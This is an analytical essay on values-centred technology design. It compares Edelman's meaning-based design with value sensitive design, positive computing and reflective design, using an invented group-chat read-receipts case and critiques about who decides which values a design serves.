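The chapter works through the case of a "founder dating" event, where people look for business partners. The narrator had found that such events suppressed a kind of vulnerability that mattered to him, so he writes about a dance workshop, also a short event for people with a shared interest, where he had been able to be vulnerable with a stranger. He and a woman exchanged a look when a man pushed in front of them in the dinner queue. Later he saw her struggling with the choreography and told her about a time when he couldn't keep up. On the third day she gestured to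 ask if she could join him for lunch in a quiet spot. After a while she sighed, and he put his plate down because he could tell she was about to say something difficult.

The designer then rewrites each moment as an action that other people might also need to take, and sketches a way to make it easier.

| Moment in the story | Hard step | Idea for the founders' event |
|---|---|---|
| He tells her about a time when he couldn't keep up | Showing compassion | A host reads out founders' hardships anonymously, and people respond aloud |
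| He decides that he might make friends with her | Assessing who seems worth getting to know better | Everyone agrees beforehand to invite at most one person to something unrelated to business |
| She sighs before speaking, and he puts down his plate | Creating a slow pace | Pairs leave ten seconds of silence between sentences, and can move on to areas with longer timers |
| He smiles back at her in the queue | Finding someone trustworthy | Each guest brings a testimonial that somebody has trusted them with a secret |

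A sketch should make the step easier but leave people to take it themselves. An app that automatically sent a sympathetic message would save a founder some effort, but the founder would not have shown compassion.

These sketches are exercises in imagination, and some would probably put founders off, such as the one in which everybody puts their head in very cold water before sharing an embarrassing moment. A more serious weakness is that the analysis rests on one story, which the designer chose and remembered. According to the chapter, a hard step must be necessary in many stories about the value, but a designer can't tell from a single workshop whether slowness was essential or just pleasant. Interviewing several people with the same value would help.

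The technique is more convincing as a way to catch bad ideas. In *Weaving the Social Fabric*, Edelman describes how a mentor, Bret, helped him do long, uncertain projects. Bret invited him to dinner, then to present to his lab. The presentation went badly, so Bret took him aside and gave him good feedback, and Edelman acted on it. A designer who didn't know this history might build an app with buttons for requesting and accepting mentorships. The number of "mentorships" could then rise every month even if no one had gained a mentor.

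### Spaces and role-plays

The lecture divides designs into funnels, tubes and spaces. A funnel gets everyone to do the same thing, as a supermarket checkout does. A tube takes each person to their own goal, as a search engine does. In a space, such as a journal, a jam session or a talk around a campfire, people explore and act on their values. Edelman's test is whether people would speed the activity up if they could. They would shorten a taxi ride but not a good jam session. A product can be more than one of these. A messaging app is a tube for someone sending an address and can also be a space for thinking about which friends to stay in touch with.

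Designers who treat a space as a tube may damage it by making it smoother. Edelman's example is jury duty, in which jurors swear an oath, leave their daily lives and deliberate in a closed room. A team that wanted a quick and painless experience might keep the jurors apart, simplify the evidence and collect their judgements on a few screens. Jurors would find this process easier, but they would judge less carefully.

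Edelman advises designers to begin prototyping without paper or screens. The designer first sits down with someone who holds the value and invents an activity that supports it. Next, a roomful of people do a role-play with the same rules and relationships as the intended design. The designer can then see how people with other strategies behave, whether they put pressure on each other, and what norms develop. The role-play lets people try out social rules before the design is built, as the UTOPIA team's wooden mice let typographers try out a tool that didn't exist yet.

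For an existing system, the textbook suggests first inventing a bad game. A team concerned that Facebook's news feed suppresses open-minded political debate would write rules for a role-play that suppresses it in the same way. They would change the rules until the value became easier to live by, then work out equivalent changes to the news feed. Playing the game with volunteers in a room will reveal some problems early, but the volunteers know they are playing and can see each other's faces, unlike most people who argue on Facebook.

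In The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman on the Power of Values*, Edelman suggests changing the news feed so that when someone posts a political story, the site prompts them to say why they care about it. A person who shares news about coal miners might value the relationships in their small town, which economic decline is endangering. The site would display this value prominently, with the link below it.

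The last practices are those of argumentation, in which designers have to explain to colleagues or funders which values they chose and why their design supports those values better than the alternatives do. Hard steps help here because they let designers say something more concrete than that a product will "build community".

### Edelman's criticism of other methods

Edelman offers his method as a response to what he calls values-misalignment, when something people have built makes it hard for them to live by their values. His examples include a shallow dinner conversation among people who want a deeper one and a promotions process that leads honest employees to withhold information. He distinguishes a hard problem, where people disagree about values or have no time to think, from an easy one, where they roughly agree and have time to design carefully. In his view, popular methods often fail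 even at the easy problem.

Mechanism design sets up rules and incentives so that people who pursue their own interests produce a good overall result. Edelman thinks it rests on an inaccurate model of human beings, and blames it for badges, points and bureaucracy. Experience design guides users through an experience intended to feel good, but a delightful product can still leave them isolated. He objects that design thinking doesn't include finding out what is meaningful to people, or whether a product supports it. Red teaming, in which a team imagines how malicious users could abuse a system, helps limit abuse, but Edelman argues that clickbait, polarisation and office politics come mainly from ordinary people struggling to live by their values.

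The point about red teaming is persuasive because it explains what the method is good for and what it misses. The other points are broad. Edelman doesn't examine particular projects that used these methods, and a team that practises design thinking could ask about meaning without changing much else.

Edelman's overview also doesn't discuss value sensitive design, reflective design or positive computing, and its criticisms don't easily apply to them. Researchers in value sensitive design ask people what they value, and METUX was built to detect products that feel good to use but make the rest of life worse. The overview therefore gives reasons to want a method that takes values seriously, but not to prefer his to the ones that already existed.

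### The redesign at Even.com

The main commercial example is Even, a financial app for workers in the United States. The Index Project's *Even* (2019) describes a service that lets people draw their pay on demand, budget and save automatically. Workers got it through employers including Walmart and PayPal, according to ERE's short profile of the founder, *Jon Schlossberg*.

According to a brief account by the School for Social Design, a student named Will led a major redesign that reorganised the app around values related to becoming financially empowered, rather than the user's goal of getting a low-cost loan. The school says its methods helped the company define what empowerment meant to users, test the redesign and monitor those values through surveys and dashboards.

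A small example shows the difference between the goal and the value. A cashier who needs 60 dollars before Friday will be satisfied with a quick, cheap loan. But she might also want to know, at the start of the month, whether she will be able to buy her son's shoes. Edelman suggests that meaning for users of a financial tool may involve understanding which purchases will be possible and when. An app could make loans faster every year without giving her that understanding.

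The school doesn't give a date for the redesign or report what the surveys found, including whether users borrowed less, saved more or felt more in control. The Index Project's description of a service with "no loans, no interest" is consistent with the redesign, but a company might drop loans for many reasons. According to the school, a working company found the method usable. It is not known whether customers were better off, though the dashboards should have contained some evidence.

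### Evidence from outside the school

Most of the other evidence also comes from people who developed or taught the method. The School for Social Design says that hundreds of people have taken its course, which had one instructor for every six students. RadicalxChange reports that teams at Facebook, Google and Apple adopted "Time Well Spent" metrics, Edelman's term for measures of whether people's time online was worthwhile. Those metrics came before the method he was teaching in 2021, and adoption alone doesn't show that users benefited.

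Edelman describes an informal experiment in Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he had a group argue about policy on a video call, and they soon formed hostile camps. He then asked what they found meaningful about how they were living, such as keeping their grandparents safe. Within half an hour, they were working out how to help each other. This is encouraging, but the task had also changed from debating what everyone should have to do to discussing how people could help. No other group did the second task without discussing sources of meaning, so the change of task might explain the friendlier mood.

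No independent evaluation of the design method appears to have been published. A fairly simple one would give two groups of designers the same brief, teach hard steps to only one group, and have participants try the resulting designs without knowing which group made them. Researchers could also check whether two interviewers who spoke to the same person wrote similar values cards. If they didn't, the cards would partly record the interviewers' own ideas.

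Greenberg's questions come closest to outside scrutiny. He pointed out that some people care about staying alive for its own sake, while others say that an instant, painless death would be bad only for those they left behind. Edelman wasn't sure what to make of this difference, but he doubted that it was about sources of meaning, because he looks for choices that feel meaningful to the person making them. This approach ties values to behaviour that somebody can check, but it also means that a designer could collect every card a person had to offer and still miss something they cared about deeply.

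Greenberg also asked how sources of meaning differ from intrinsic values, the things people value for their own sake. Edelman wasn't sure that they do, but added that instrumental to intrinsic is "a bit of a spectrum". When Greenberg asked for an example from the middle, Edelman gave that of a spouse, since people want certain ways of relating to someone and, in practice, having a life partner is the best way to get them. This answer is reasonable, but it creates a problem for meaningful choice, because the 2021 proposal counts some choices and excludes others, and so needs a sharp line between them. If there is only a spectrum, somebody has to choose a cut-off or give choices different weights, and companies would have an interest in where the line fell.

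Edelman concedes that his approach demands more introspection and articulacy than revealed preference does, and that its results are much harder to verify. Revealed preference can rely on clicks, but his approach asks people to explain things like what they attend to when a friend is upset, which not everybody can do. The people who explain it best may get the most accurate cards, and so the designs that suit them best. A skilled interviewer can help the others find words, but might suggest a value they don't have. Edelman wasn't sure that these problems could be overcome. He hoped that hundreds of interviews by hand would show how to build software for "assisted introspection", and that data from tens of thousands of automated interviews would make it possible to infer people's values from existing records.

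## Whether a value is a principle, a need or a way of paying attention

People who agree that technology should serve human values often disagree about what a value is. Shilton describes a continuing debate in HCI over whether values are attributes of people, features of technology or part of what people do. The four approaches differ in a similar way. Designers using value sensitive design usually start with a named principle, such as privacy, while those in positive computing usually start with a need that everybody has, such as autonomy. Reflective designers look for unexamined assumptions. Edelman treats a value as a particular person's way of paying attention.

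These definitions lead designers to ask different questions, and sometimes to build different products.

### An illustration: read receipts in a group chat

The people, quotations and figures in this example are invented. Twelve volunteers use a group messaging app to arrange lifts for elderly people who have hospital appointments. The app's maker is considering read receipts, which would let the sender of a message see who has opened it. Nina, the coordinator, would like them because she sometimes has to change a pick-up time at short notice. Omar, a nurse, would prefer not to have them. He reads messages during night shifts and answers the next day, and he doesn't want the other eleven volunteers to know that he saw a message at three in the morning and didn't reply.

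A designer using value sensitive design would first work out whom the receipts affect. The volunteers are direct stakeholders, and the passengers are indirect ones, since a passenger may wait on the pavement for an hour if a driver misses a message. The designer would then define the values at stake, probably privacy and accountability, and write questions about particular situations. They might ask Omar whether Nina may know that he has opened a message, then whether the whole group may know, and then whether his manager at the hospital may. Friedman and colleagues mention a workplace notification service, developed by Fuchs, in which one person's wish for privacy always overrides the group's wish to know what that person is doing. Friedman and colleagues also advise designers to let people turn off any underlying mechanism that releases information, and to make sure people can be confident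 that it is off.

In positive computing, the designer would focus more on how receipts affect people's autonomy, competence and relatedness. They could give receipts to some groups and not to others, then ask everyone to rate statements such as "I feel pressured to reply" and "I feel close to the people in this group". Some statements would be about life outside the app, because Omar might find the receipts easy to use and still lie awake over an unanswered message. Receipts wouldn't necessarily reduce autonomy, since a volunteer who thinks the group ought to have them and willingly turns them on is acting autonomously.

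A reflective designer might notice that Nina, Omar and the company all assume that anyone who reads a message owes the sender a prompt answer. This assumption is partly why Nina wants read receipts and why Omar dreads them. Since an interview might never expose it, the designer could use Agre's method. Messaging apps put replies at the centre and silence at the margins, so the designer would build a version that treats silence as a contribution. The volunteers would try it for a few weeks and keep logbooks.

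In meaning-based design, an interviewer would ask each person when the group chat had felt meaningful and what they were paying attention to at the time. Omar remembers a night when another driver wrote that one of the passengers had died. Omar waited until after his shift to answer, because he wanted to think about what the driver might need. He wouldn't let software write the reply, even if the driver couldn't tell the difference. Nina first talks about making sure everybody has seen the changed pick-up times, but she would gladly let software do this, so it is an instrumental policy. Later she describes looking out for volunteers who have gone quiet, in case they have taken on too much.

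| Approach | A record the designer might keep | A design that might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | Privacy: a member's right to decide who learns when they read a message. Conflicts with accountability to passengers. Three of 40 interviewees object strongly to automatic receipts. | No automatic receipts. Senders can mark a message as urgent, and drivers tap "Got it". |
| Positive computing | Pressure to reply: 4.6 out of 7 with receipts, 3.2 without. Closeness to the group: no difference. | Receipts are off unless a member turns them on, and the app never urges anyone to do so. |
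| Reflective design | Logbook, day six: "I felt rude for reading it and saying nothing. Then I wondered whose rule that was." | Readers can leave a mark on a message to show that they have thought about it and don't plan to reply. |
| Meaning-based design | Values card, "Answering with care". Omar attends to what the writer may need but hasn't asked for, and to whether he has time to think before he replies. | A reader can let the sender know that they want to answer properly later, and choose when to get a reminder. |

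All four designers might advise the company against automatic receipts, but their reasons differ, so their advice could differ too if circumstances changed. If people stopped feeling pressured after a month, the positive computing designer would have little reason left to oppose receipts. The designer using value sensitive design could still object that Omar had never agreed to release the information. Omar's values card would count against receipts only if they made it harder for him to wait.

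The records also have different gaps. Omar's card contains nothing about the passengers, and the interviewer has classed Nina's concern for getting them there on time as instrumental. Edelman's method allows for designs that simply get a task done, so a sensible team would still deal with the pick-up times. But a team that worked only from values cards could build a thoughtful chat and still have drivers miss their passengers. The value sensitive designer would be less likely to make this mistake but might never learn why Omar waits, and a "Got it" button does not help him write a better reply.

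### One word for several practices

The main reason to call meaning-based design more specific is Edelman's point that one word, such as "honesty", can cover several practices. The same could be true of "respect" among the volunteers. One of them shows respect by answering immediately, so that nobody has to wonder whether a message arrived, while Omar shows it by waiting until he can answer thoughtfully. A designer who wrote down "respect" for both could not tell from that word that read receipts suit the first volunteer much better than Omar.

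In Edelman's account, one person can also inspire a value in another. An interviewer could ask Omar when he began to wait before answering, and might learn that he picked up the habit from an older nurse who never gave bad news in a hurry. This would give the interviewer something to check, and a better idea of what Omar is trying to do than a definition of respect would.

One of Edelman's examples of a vague phrase is Facebook's "meaningful interactions", and the company's experience shows what can happen when a vague value becomes a metric. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would prioritize "meaningful social interactions" in the news feed, especially between friends and family. Software can't detect meaning directly, so the company counted actions. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like was worth one point, a reaction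 or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. A long quarrel could therefore score higher than a kind message that needed no answer. The company's researchers found that misinformation and toxic and violent content were unusually common among reshares. A more precise account of meaning might have led engineers to measure something else, but that might not have been enough, because according to the documents the company was also worried about falling engagement.

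### Working definitions and value hierarchies

Edelman's argument is a good one against single words, but researchers in value sensitive design also describe values in detail. Their account of trust, for example, is much longer than the definition in the table of thirteen values, and at least as detailed as Omar's values card. According to Friedman and colleagues, trusting someone depends on being able to judge what harm one might suffer, whether the other person has enough goodwill to avoid causing it, and whether any harm that does occur lies outside the limits of the relationship. A passenger delayed by a traffic jam may still trust the driver, since nobody expects drivers to prevent traffic jams.

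The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a way to get from such a definition to a product in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). The engineer draws up a value hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a general rule about what to do or avoid, and a requirement is specific enough to build and test. One of van de Poel's examples is housing for chickens (Delft Design for Values, 2018). Concern for animal welfare might lead to the norm that hens should have enough living space, and then to a minimum area for each bird. A European directive of 1999 requires 750 square centimetres per hen in cages with a nest and perches.

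Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes the value concrete enough to guide decisions in a particular setting. Specification requires knowledge of that setting, but a philosopher can conceptualise a value without knowing anything about hens. Van de Poel also has two tests for the step from a value to its norms. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and together the norms should be sufficient. The rule about living space passes the first test but would fail the second by itself, because a hen could have plenty of room and nowhere to lay eggs.

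A hierarchy for the group chat could start with privacy. One norm might be that nobody learns when a member has read a message unless that member has agreed. The requirements might be that read receipts are off by default, that the phone doesn't transmit reading times while they are off, and that members can change the setting for each group separately.

This hierarchy is much more specific than Omar's card about what the software must do. A programmer could start building from the hierarchy immediately, whereas a designer with the card would first have to find out what makes a thoughtful reply difficult. The card is more specific about what Omar does and why. Meaning-based design is therefore more specific about people's practices but not about products.

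Even the advantage in describing practices depends partly on the interviewer. A value sensitive designer who kept asking "Why?", as the founders recommend, could well have heard about the night when the passenger died. In meaning-based design, however, the interviewer looks for such a story from the start and has a standard form for recording it.

Some critics still find the older approaches vague. A 2021 article on urban technologies, listed in Delft Design for Values' *TU Delft publications*, makes this criticism of both value sensitive design and the related "design for values". It objects to how people in these fields talk about "values", a problem that a precise set of requirements for one product wouldn't necessarily fix.

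Somebody also has to choose the value at the top of a value hierarchy. If they choose privacy and that is the wrong value, an engineer can add any number of norms and requirements below it without finding this out.

### Values that a list can hide

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche made a similar objection to value sensitive design. They were concerned that its published list of values gave special status to those that HCI researchers had already studied, when the people who would use a system might care about something quite different. The usual order of work could make this worse, because researchers who define values before fieldwork may then ask only about those values.

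In value sensitive design, researchers can use empirical investigations to correct conceptual ones. But this safeguard works only if the interviewer recognises when an answer doesn't fit the existing concepts. An interviewer with a list of twelve values in mind may record an unfamiliar answer as the closest value on it.

Le Dantec and colleagues wanted researchers to discover values by working with the people concerned, and illustrated this with three case studies. They recommended the photo elicitation interview, in which participants take photographs and then talk about them with a researcher. This gives participants more control over where the interview goes. Nina, for example, might bring a photograph of the blanket she keeps in her car and talk about how frightened some passengers are on the way to hospital, which she would probably not mention if asked about privacy or accountability.

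Case studies like these can show that photographs help people talk about values in their own terms. To find out how much interviewers miss when they use a list of values, researchers would also need to have a second team interview similar people using the list.

Pommeranz and colleagues (2011) compared photo elicitation with a standard values questionnaire and a photo-tagging exercise. Photo elicitation produced fuller descriptions, more closely tied to particular situations, but it did not reveal how people's values affected their behaviour, decisions and trade-offs. Edelman's method is meant to fill this gap, because attentional policies guide choices. A similar comparison could test whether interviews for values cards do better.

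### Long-distance relationships in an Arabic cultural context

Research on couples shows more concretely what a designer's categories might miss. In *(Whose) value-sensitive design*, Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley (2011) studied how 11 Arab people used technology in long-distance romantic relationships. The researchers used ethnography partly to see their own values as unfamiliar, and developed themes from their observations instead of starting with a fixed set.

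Some of what Alsheikh and colleagues found resembled earlier research on intimacy in the West, but there were important differences, which they connected to expectations of men and women in Arabic culture. Participants used technology to carry out the conventional roles attached to these expectations. The researchers related these practices to Islamic values of supporting and protecting women, and drew on Islamic feminist theories, among others, to interpret them. In an earlier workshop paper on Arab couples, *Understanding online communication through Arab eyes*, Lindley, Rode and Alsheikh (2010) had argued that communication technology has Western values designed into it, and that Arabic values influence how people use and adapt it.

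The thirteen values in the 2006 table do not include support or protection, although human welfare covers part of each. Suppose a man expects his partner to message him when she gets home. A designer who started with privacy might see this as surveillance and try to make it harder. The woman might see it as care, control or some of each, and the designer would have to ask her. A read receipt could reassure this couple, intrude on them or let them avoid a longer conversation.

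A study of eleven people can't establish what Arabs in general value, and it can't easily separate the effects of religion, gender and distance. But it gives designers good reason to suspect that categories developed in one culture will mislead them about what people are doing in another.

### Borning and Muller on universal values

Borning, who helped develop value sensitive design, responded to this kind of criticism with Michael Muller in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). They thought the approach claimed too much, particularly that some values are universal. They warned that believing in universal values has sometimes led people to think that their own group, culture or religion is the keeper of those values and should impose them on others.

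Borning and Muller also thought that this commitment had probably discouraged researchers from adopting value sensitive design. Some researchers have used the approach without it. Johri and Nair (2011), for example, applied value sensitive design to an e-governance project in India but rejected its position on universal values.

One response is to treat whether values are universal as an empirical question, as the founders already do. Borning and Muller did not think this removed the danger, because people have often used supposedly scientific findings to justify abuse. Researchers also interpret the evidence differently. Saab (2008) associates privacy and autonomy with individualist cultures, and values such as group cohesion with collectivist ones, but acknowledges that this model needs more testing.

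Part of that disagreement may come from different meanings of "autonomy". In self-determination theory, people are autonomous when they act willingly, and someone can willingly put their family's wishes first. Value sensitive design defines autonomy in terms of a person's own goals, which makes it easier to associate with individualism. Psychologists could therefore be right that everyone needs autonomy in the first sense, even if Saab is right that cultures differ in how much they value it in the second.

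Borning and Muller recommended that value sensitive design take no official position on whether values are universal, and that researchers adopt and defend their own position for each project. This is a reasonable way to let people with different philosophies use the same methods, but it leaves the question open. A team designing an app for forty countries would still have to decide whether privacy should mean the same thing in all of them.

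Borning and Muller were less critical of lists of values than Le Dantec and colleagues. A list can remind designers of concerns they would otherwise overlook, and some projects don't have the time or money to start with fieldwork. Borning and Muller wanted lists to serve as suggestions and to be accompanied by a description of who wrote them, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. This seems the better policy, because designers without a written list still have ideas about which values matter, and unwritten ideas are harder to challenge.

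The argument about universality may be difficult to settle because the answer depends on how values are described. Friedman and colleagues, the founders of value sensitive design, observe that abstract descriptions tend to reveal what people have in common, while descriptions of concrete acts tend to reveal cultural differences. For example, almost everybody may want some control over what others know about them, but people can still disagree about whether when they read a message is private. Friedman and colleagues want designers to work at both levels.

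Values cards are at the concrete end of this range. A designer who collects them will nearly always find differences, even among people who would all agree that privacy matters. The cards help the designer decide what to build for those people, but they are poor evidence against universal values.

Edelman's method has no list of approved values, but it doesn't count ideas about how everyone should behave as values, including ideas about roles, such as how a father should act. Expectations about roles were central to Alsheikh and colleagues' findings. An interviewer using Edelman's method could write a card about how one man attends to whether his partner feels safe, but the card would leave out his belief that men in general ought to do this, even if he mentioned that belief first.

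## Who decides which values a design should serve

Even after describing a value precisely, a designer still has to decide whether to build for it. Suppose a company is designing an app that assigns shifts to home care workers. One worker, Marta, tells an interviewer that it matters to her never to let a client down, even on her day off. The app could alert her whenever another carer calls in sick. But Marta has spent years under managers who gave the fewest hours to anyone who refused a shift. Constant availability may be part of the life she wants, or she may have got used to a bad arrangement. Philosophers call a preference formed in the second way an adaptive preference.

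Whoever decides whether to build the alert could rely on moral theory, a critical designer's judgement, psychological research or what Marta says.

### Four kinds of authority

A moral theory can give reasons that don't depend on what the people involved want. If carers are entitled to rest, the company should protect Marta's day off whether or not she asks for it. Such reasons matter most for people who have learned to expect little. The danger is paternalism, which means overriding people's judgement for their own good. A philosopher who has never met Marta could dismiss as exploitation something she is rightly proud of.

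A critical designer may notice a problem that nobody has complained about. Marta, her manager and her clients may all assume that a gap in the rota is a carer's problem to solve, and an interview could easily miss that assumption. Reflective designers leave people free to keep an assumption they have become aware of, which limits the paternalism, but the designer still chooses which assumption to expose. The audience may also miss the criticism. In *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) describes showing people designs for fictional products meant to make them think about privacy. Some viewers did not recognise the designs as critical, and Wong worried that others could use such work to promote what it criticised.

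Psychologists can check the designer's theory and Marta's account against evidence from many people. If the evidence shows that carers who are always on call feel controlled and sleep badly, the company can't easily dismiss this as one designer's opinion. But research on needs can't settle how to weigh Marta's free time against a client's need for breakfast. A team might also treat a wellbeing score as permission to manage her life. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, sets three conditions for steering users. The technology must not significantly block or burden their options, they must know that it is influencing them and how, and the influence must serve their interests and fit their own goals. An app that hid Sunday shifts from Marta to make her rest would fail the first condition and probably the second.

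Marta knows her clients, finances and history, and she will have to live with the result. Edelman takes seriously the worry that anyone who looks past people's choices will impose "better values" on them. He answers that people do have wise values, but their choices don't settle what those values are. An interviewer using his method would ask Marta whether she would still stay available if refusing a shift had no consequences for her. If she wouldn't, her policy of staying available is instrumental and doesn't count as a value.

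This question works well for detecting pressure Marta is under now, but less well if pressure has shaped what she admires. Someone who grew up hearing that a good woman never refuses to help may sincerely regard constant availability as part of living well, and pass every test Edelman proposes. The interviewer also has some authority, because the interviewer judges whether Marta's answers pass.

### Manders-Huits's objections to value sensitive design

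In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design relied too much on what stakeholders happened to value. She also objected that its founders gave no clear method for identifying stakeholders. If the team designing the shift app overlooks clients' relatives, it won't hear from the daughter who has to leave work when no carer arrives.

Manders-Huits's other main objection was that finding out what people value does not show what is right. A survey might show that most managers, clients and carers value constant availability, but the company would still need a reason to think that encouraging it is right. Philosophers use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for inferring what someone ought to do from facts about what people value. Manders-Huits concluded that designers needed an ethical theory to supply the missing reason.

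Jacobs, who has made the same case with Alina Huldtgren, describes two further problems. Without a theory, designers can't justify putting one value ahead of another when the two conflict. They may also present their own moral judgements as if the method had produced them, and so claim an authority they haven't earned.

The broad definition of a value makes the problem worse. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors count morning tea as a value, and proposes that designers first investigate which values are moral, meaning that they override others. The founders concentrate on ethical matters, but a team could still be unsure whether Marta's availability is a moral value like justice.

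Reviews of published projects support the objection about stakeholders. Winkler and Spiekermann examined 17 projects and found that many had not identified their stakeholders accurately, according to Cenci and Cawthorne's *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020). In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI and found that researchers rarely explained how they had analyzed stakeholders. Without that explanation, readers can't check whom the researchers left out, though the analysis itself may have been sound.

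### Replies from within the tradition

According to Cociancig and Heuer, Friedman and Hendry describe moral discourse as "rife with disagreement" and regard value sensitive design's lack of a fixed ethical theory as a form of adaptability. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, combined value sensitive design with care ethics to study healthcare robots. Friedman and Hendry's defence is reasonable, because a method tied to one theory would be of little use to teams that rejected it. But each team must then choose its own theory, and could choose one that permits what it already wanted to do.

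The founders give a more practical answer about stakeholders, offering rules for stakeholder analysis and "stakeholder tokens", which *About VSD* presents as a way to find direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. Value source analysis, which the UrbanSim team used, makes it harder for designers to pass off their own opinions as findings. These methods answer much of the criticism in principle, although the reviews suggest that many researchers don't use them or don't report using them.

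In their report on the "grand challenges" of value sensitive design, Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the approach needs an ethical theory. They think one could make decisions about value tensions more systematic and stop designers from relying too heavily on their own preferences or those of the most powerful group. But they also ask who would supply the ethical expertise, and who would have the moral authority to draw up a definitive list of values. They accept that some tensions have no solution, such as when two people's claims to autonomy conflict and no single design can fully respect both.

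The same report points out that researchers exercise power by running a study. They decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what to count as a finding. Adopting an ethical theory would give other people a standard to hold the researchers to, though it would not remove this power.

Researchers at Delft take a firmer position. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* argues that designers should examine stakeholders' values critically, because a design should be morally acceptable as well as socially accepted. The shift alert, for example, could be popular with everyone who uses it and still be a way of getting carers to work on their days off.

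### A list of entitlements or a public debate

Two proposals to supply the missing moral foundation draw on Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach. Jacobs adds Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities to value sensitive design. The list includes good health, bodily integrity, emotional attachments, play, and control over one's political and material environment. Every person is entitled to at least a threshold level of each capability. Jacobs treats a design that leaves some of its intended users below the threshold as a sign of possible injustice.

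One of Jacobs's examples is a town hall with two steps at the entrance and a raised doorsill. Most visitors hardly notice them, but someone in a wheelchair can't get into the building where the town makes its political decisions. On this view, the design is unjust even if residents say in a survey that they are satisfied with it.

Critics say such a list is paternalistic because it bypasses the people it will be applied to. Jacobs replies that Nussbaum kept the list abstract and open to revision so that people could work out what each capability means locally. Jacobs also recommends that designers act as what Rutger Claassen calls "philosopher-investigators", who learn from public debate and empirical research but may still conclude that a widely held moral belief is wrong. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did roughly this when they based in-depth interviews on Nussbaum's list and then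 changed the list in response. Their work is a good precedent for revising the list, but Jacobs illustrates the full design framework only with a hypothetical therapy chatbot.

Cenci and Cawthorne prefer Sen's version of the capability approach, which has no fixed list of capabilities. They object that in many projects the designers or funders choose the values paternalistically, or take them from a ready-made framework. They want as many interested people as possible to debate and rank the values. Their case study is a drone that the organisation WeRobotics flew between the Peruvian city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea to carry medical supplies and blood samples. Cenci and Cawthorne analysed the values behind the drone and redesigned it. They used the case study to expose gaps in value sensitive design, so it doesn't test whether public deliberation would fill those gaps.

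A debate could help Marta, who might discover that other carers resent being on call as much as she does. It could also go badly if her manager was in the room. The two proposals overlap, because Jacobs also wants stakeholders to help specify the capabilities. They differ most when a fair discussion ends in a decision that leaves someone badly off. That person could use Nussbaum's list to object to the result, whereas a purely procedural approach would mainly let them ask for another discussion.

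### What Edelman leaves out

Edelman avoids much of this dispute by narrowing what counts as a value. He excludes what he calls social visions, or views about what is right for everyone or for a group, such as what a nation should be like. He also excludes political causes, like inclusiveness and freedom, and standards that people push each other to meet, like dress codes.

Under Edelman's definition, whether being inclusive is a value depends on why a person does it. Someone who tries to be inclusive only to spread a social vision, or to conform to one, has an instrumental policy. But a team leader might look around each meeting for the person who hasn't spoken, and regard this as part of leading well. That would count as a value, though the interviewer would probably describe it on the card without using the word "inclusive".

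Two carers may vote for opposing parties and disagree about who should pay for care, yet both attend to whether a client feels rushed. A designer can help them do that without first settling how the state should fund care. Edelman also argues that teams that start with an ideal such as "inclusive" or "decentralised" tend to forget specific effects on people, such as whether they can be creative or take charge. Interviewing people about particular moments should reveal some of these effects.

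Leaving out social visions also leaves out many claims of justice, because they are views about how everyone should live together. A wheelchair user who says all citizens should be able to enter the town hall is expressing a social vision, so an interviewer using Edelman's method would leave it off her values card. The interviewer might instead write a card about speaking up for her neighbours. The inaccessible entrance would then count as an obstacle to living by that value, and the designers might well add a ramp. But she would be entitled to enter even if she found council meetings tedious, and a record of what she finds meaningful doesn't capture that entitlement.

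She would also have to be interviewed in the first place. Value sensitive design has a step for finding indirect stakeholders, which led researchers to question the people a camera was filming as well as those watching the screen. Edelman's 2021 draft describes interviewing the person who makes a choice but has no comparable step for finding others whom the choice affects. A team could fix this gap fairly easily by doing a stakeholder analysis before its first interview. Making room for claims of justice would be harder, since the team would have to change the definition of a value or keep a second kind of record.

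Edelman offers the method only for the "easy problem" of values-misalignment, in which stakeholders roughly agree. He gives three examples of the "hard problem": leaders who profess certain values but secretly pursue a different agenda, designers and users whose values differ, and competition so fierce that nobody has time to think ahead. He thinks popular methods often fail even at the easy problem, so a method for it would still be worth having.

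But many commercial products involve at least one of his hard cases. Marta's manager may care about clients as sincerely as she does and still want to fill shifts as cheaply as possible. Friedman and colleagues ask whether shifting a debate to values helps when people's interests conflict. Talking about values might make Marta's conversation with her manager friendlier, but somebody would still have to pay for a spare carer.

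### Values work inside companies

The company that makes a product may overrule its designers and users even when they agree with each other. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) recounts a 2018 conversation with "Francine", who worked on user experience (UX) at a large business software company. Francine and her colleagues had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families trying to cross a border. When the client asked for help with its software, she and a co-worker drafted a letter explaining that this violated their personal values.

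Her immediate manager was supportive, but the issue went to senior management. As Francine remembered it, a chief officer basically told them to do their jobs. She recalled the officer warning that an exception would "open a can of worms" because anyone could then refuse work over personal values. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine was glad not to do the work herself but frustrated that nobody had addressed the harm.

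The officer had a point, since a company could hardly let each employee veto its clients. But the argument was about who had the right to refuse, and it didn't settle whether the company should be helping this client at all. Wong points out that Francine had noticed a problem and raised it, which is what most tools for ethical design are meant to get people to do, but she lacked the power to change the decision.

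Katie Shilton studied more favourable conditions, among engineers in an academic research setting. As Wong's 2020 dissertation explains, Shilton's ethnographic research identified seven "values levers", practices that led the engineers to discuss values and treat them as relevant to their work:

- working in an interdisciplinary team
- seeking funding
- testing the system on themselves
- designing around constraints
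- meeting the requirements of a research ethics board
- taking up the concerns of a leader who advocated for values
- taking up the concerns of a team member who did so.

A product team in a company may have no ethics board to satisfy, and its funding may depend on sales.

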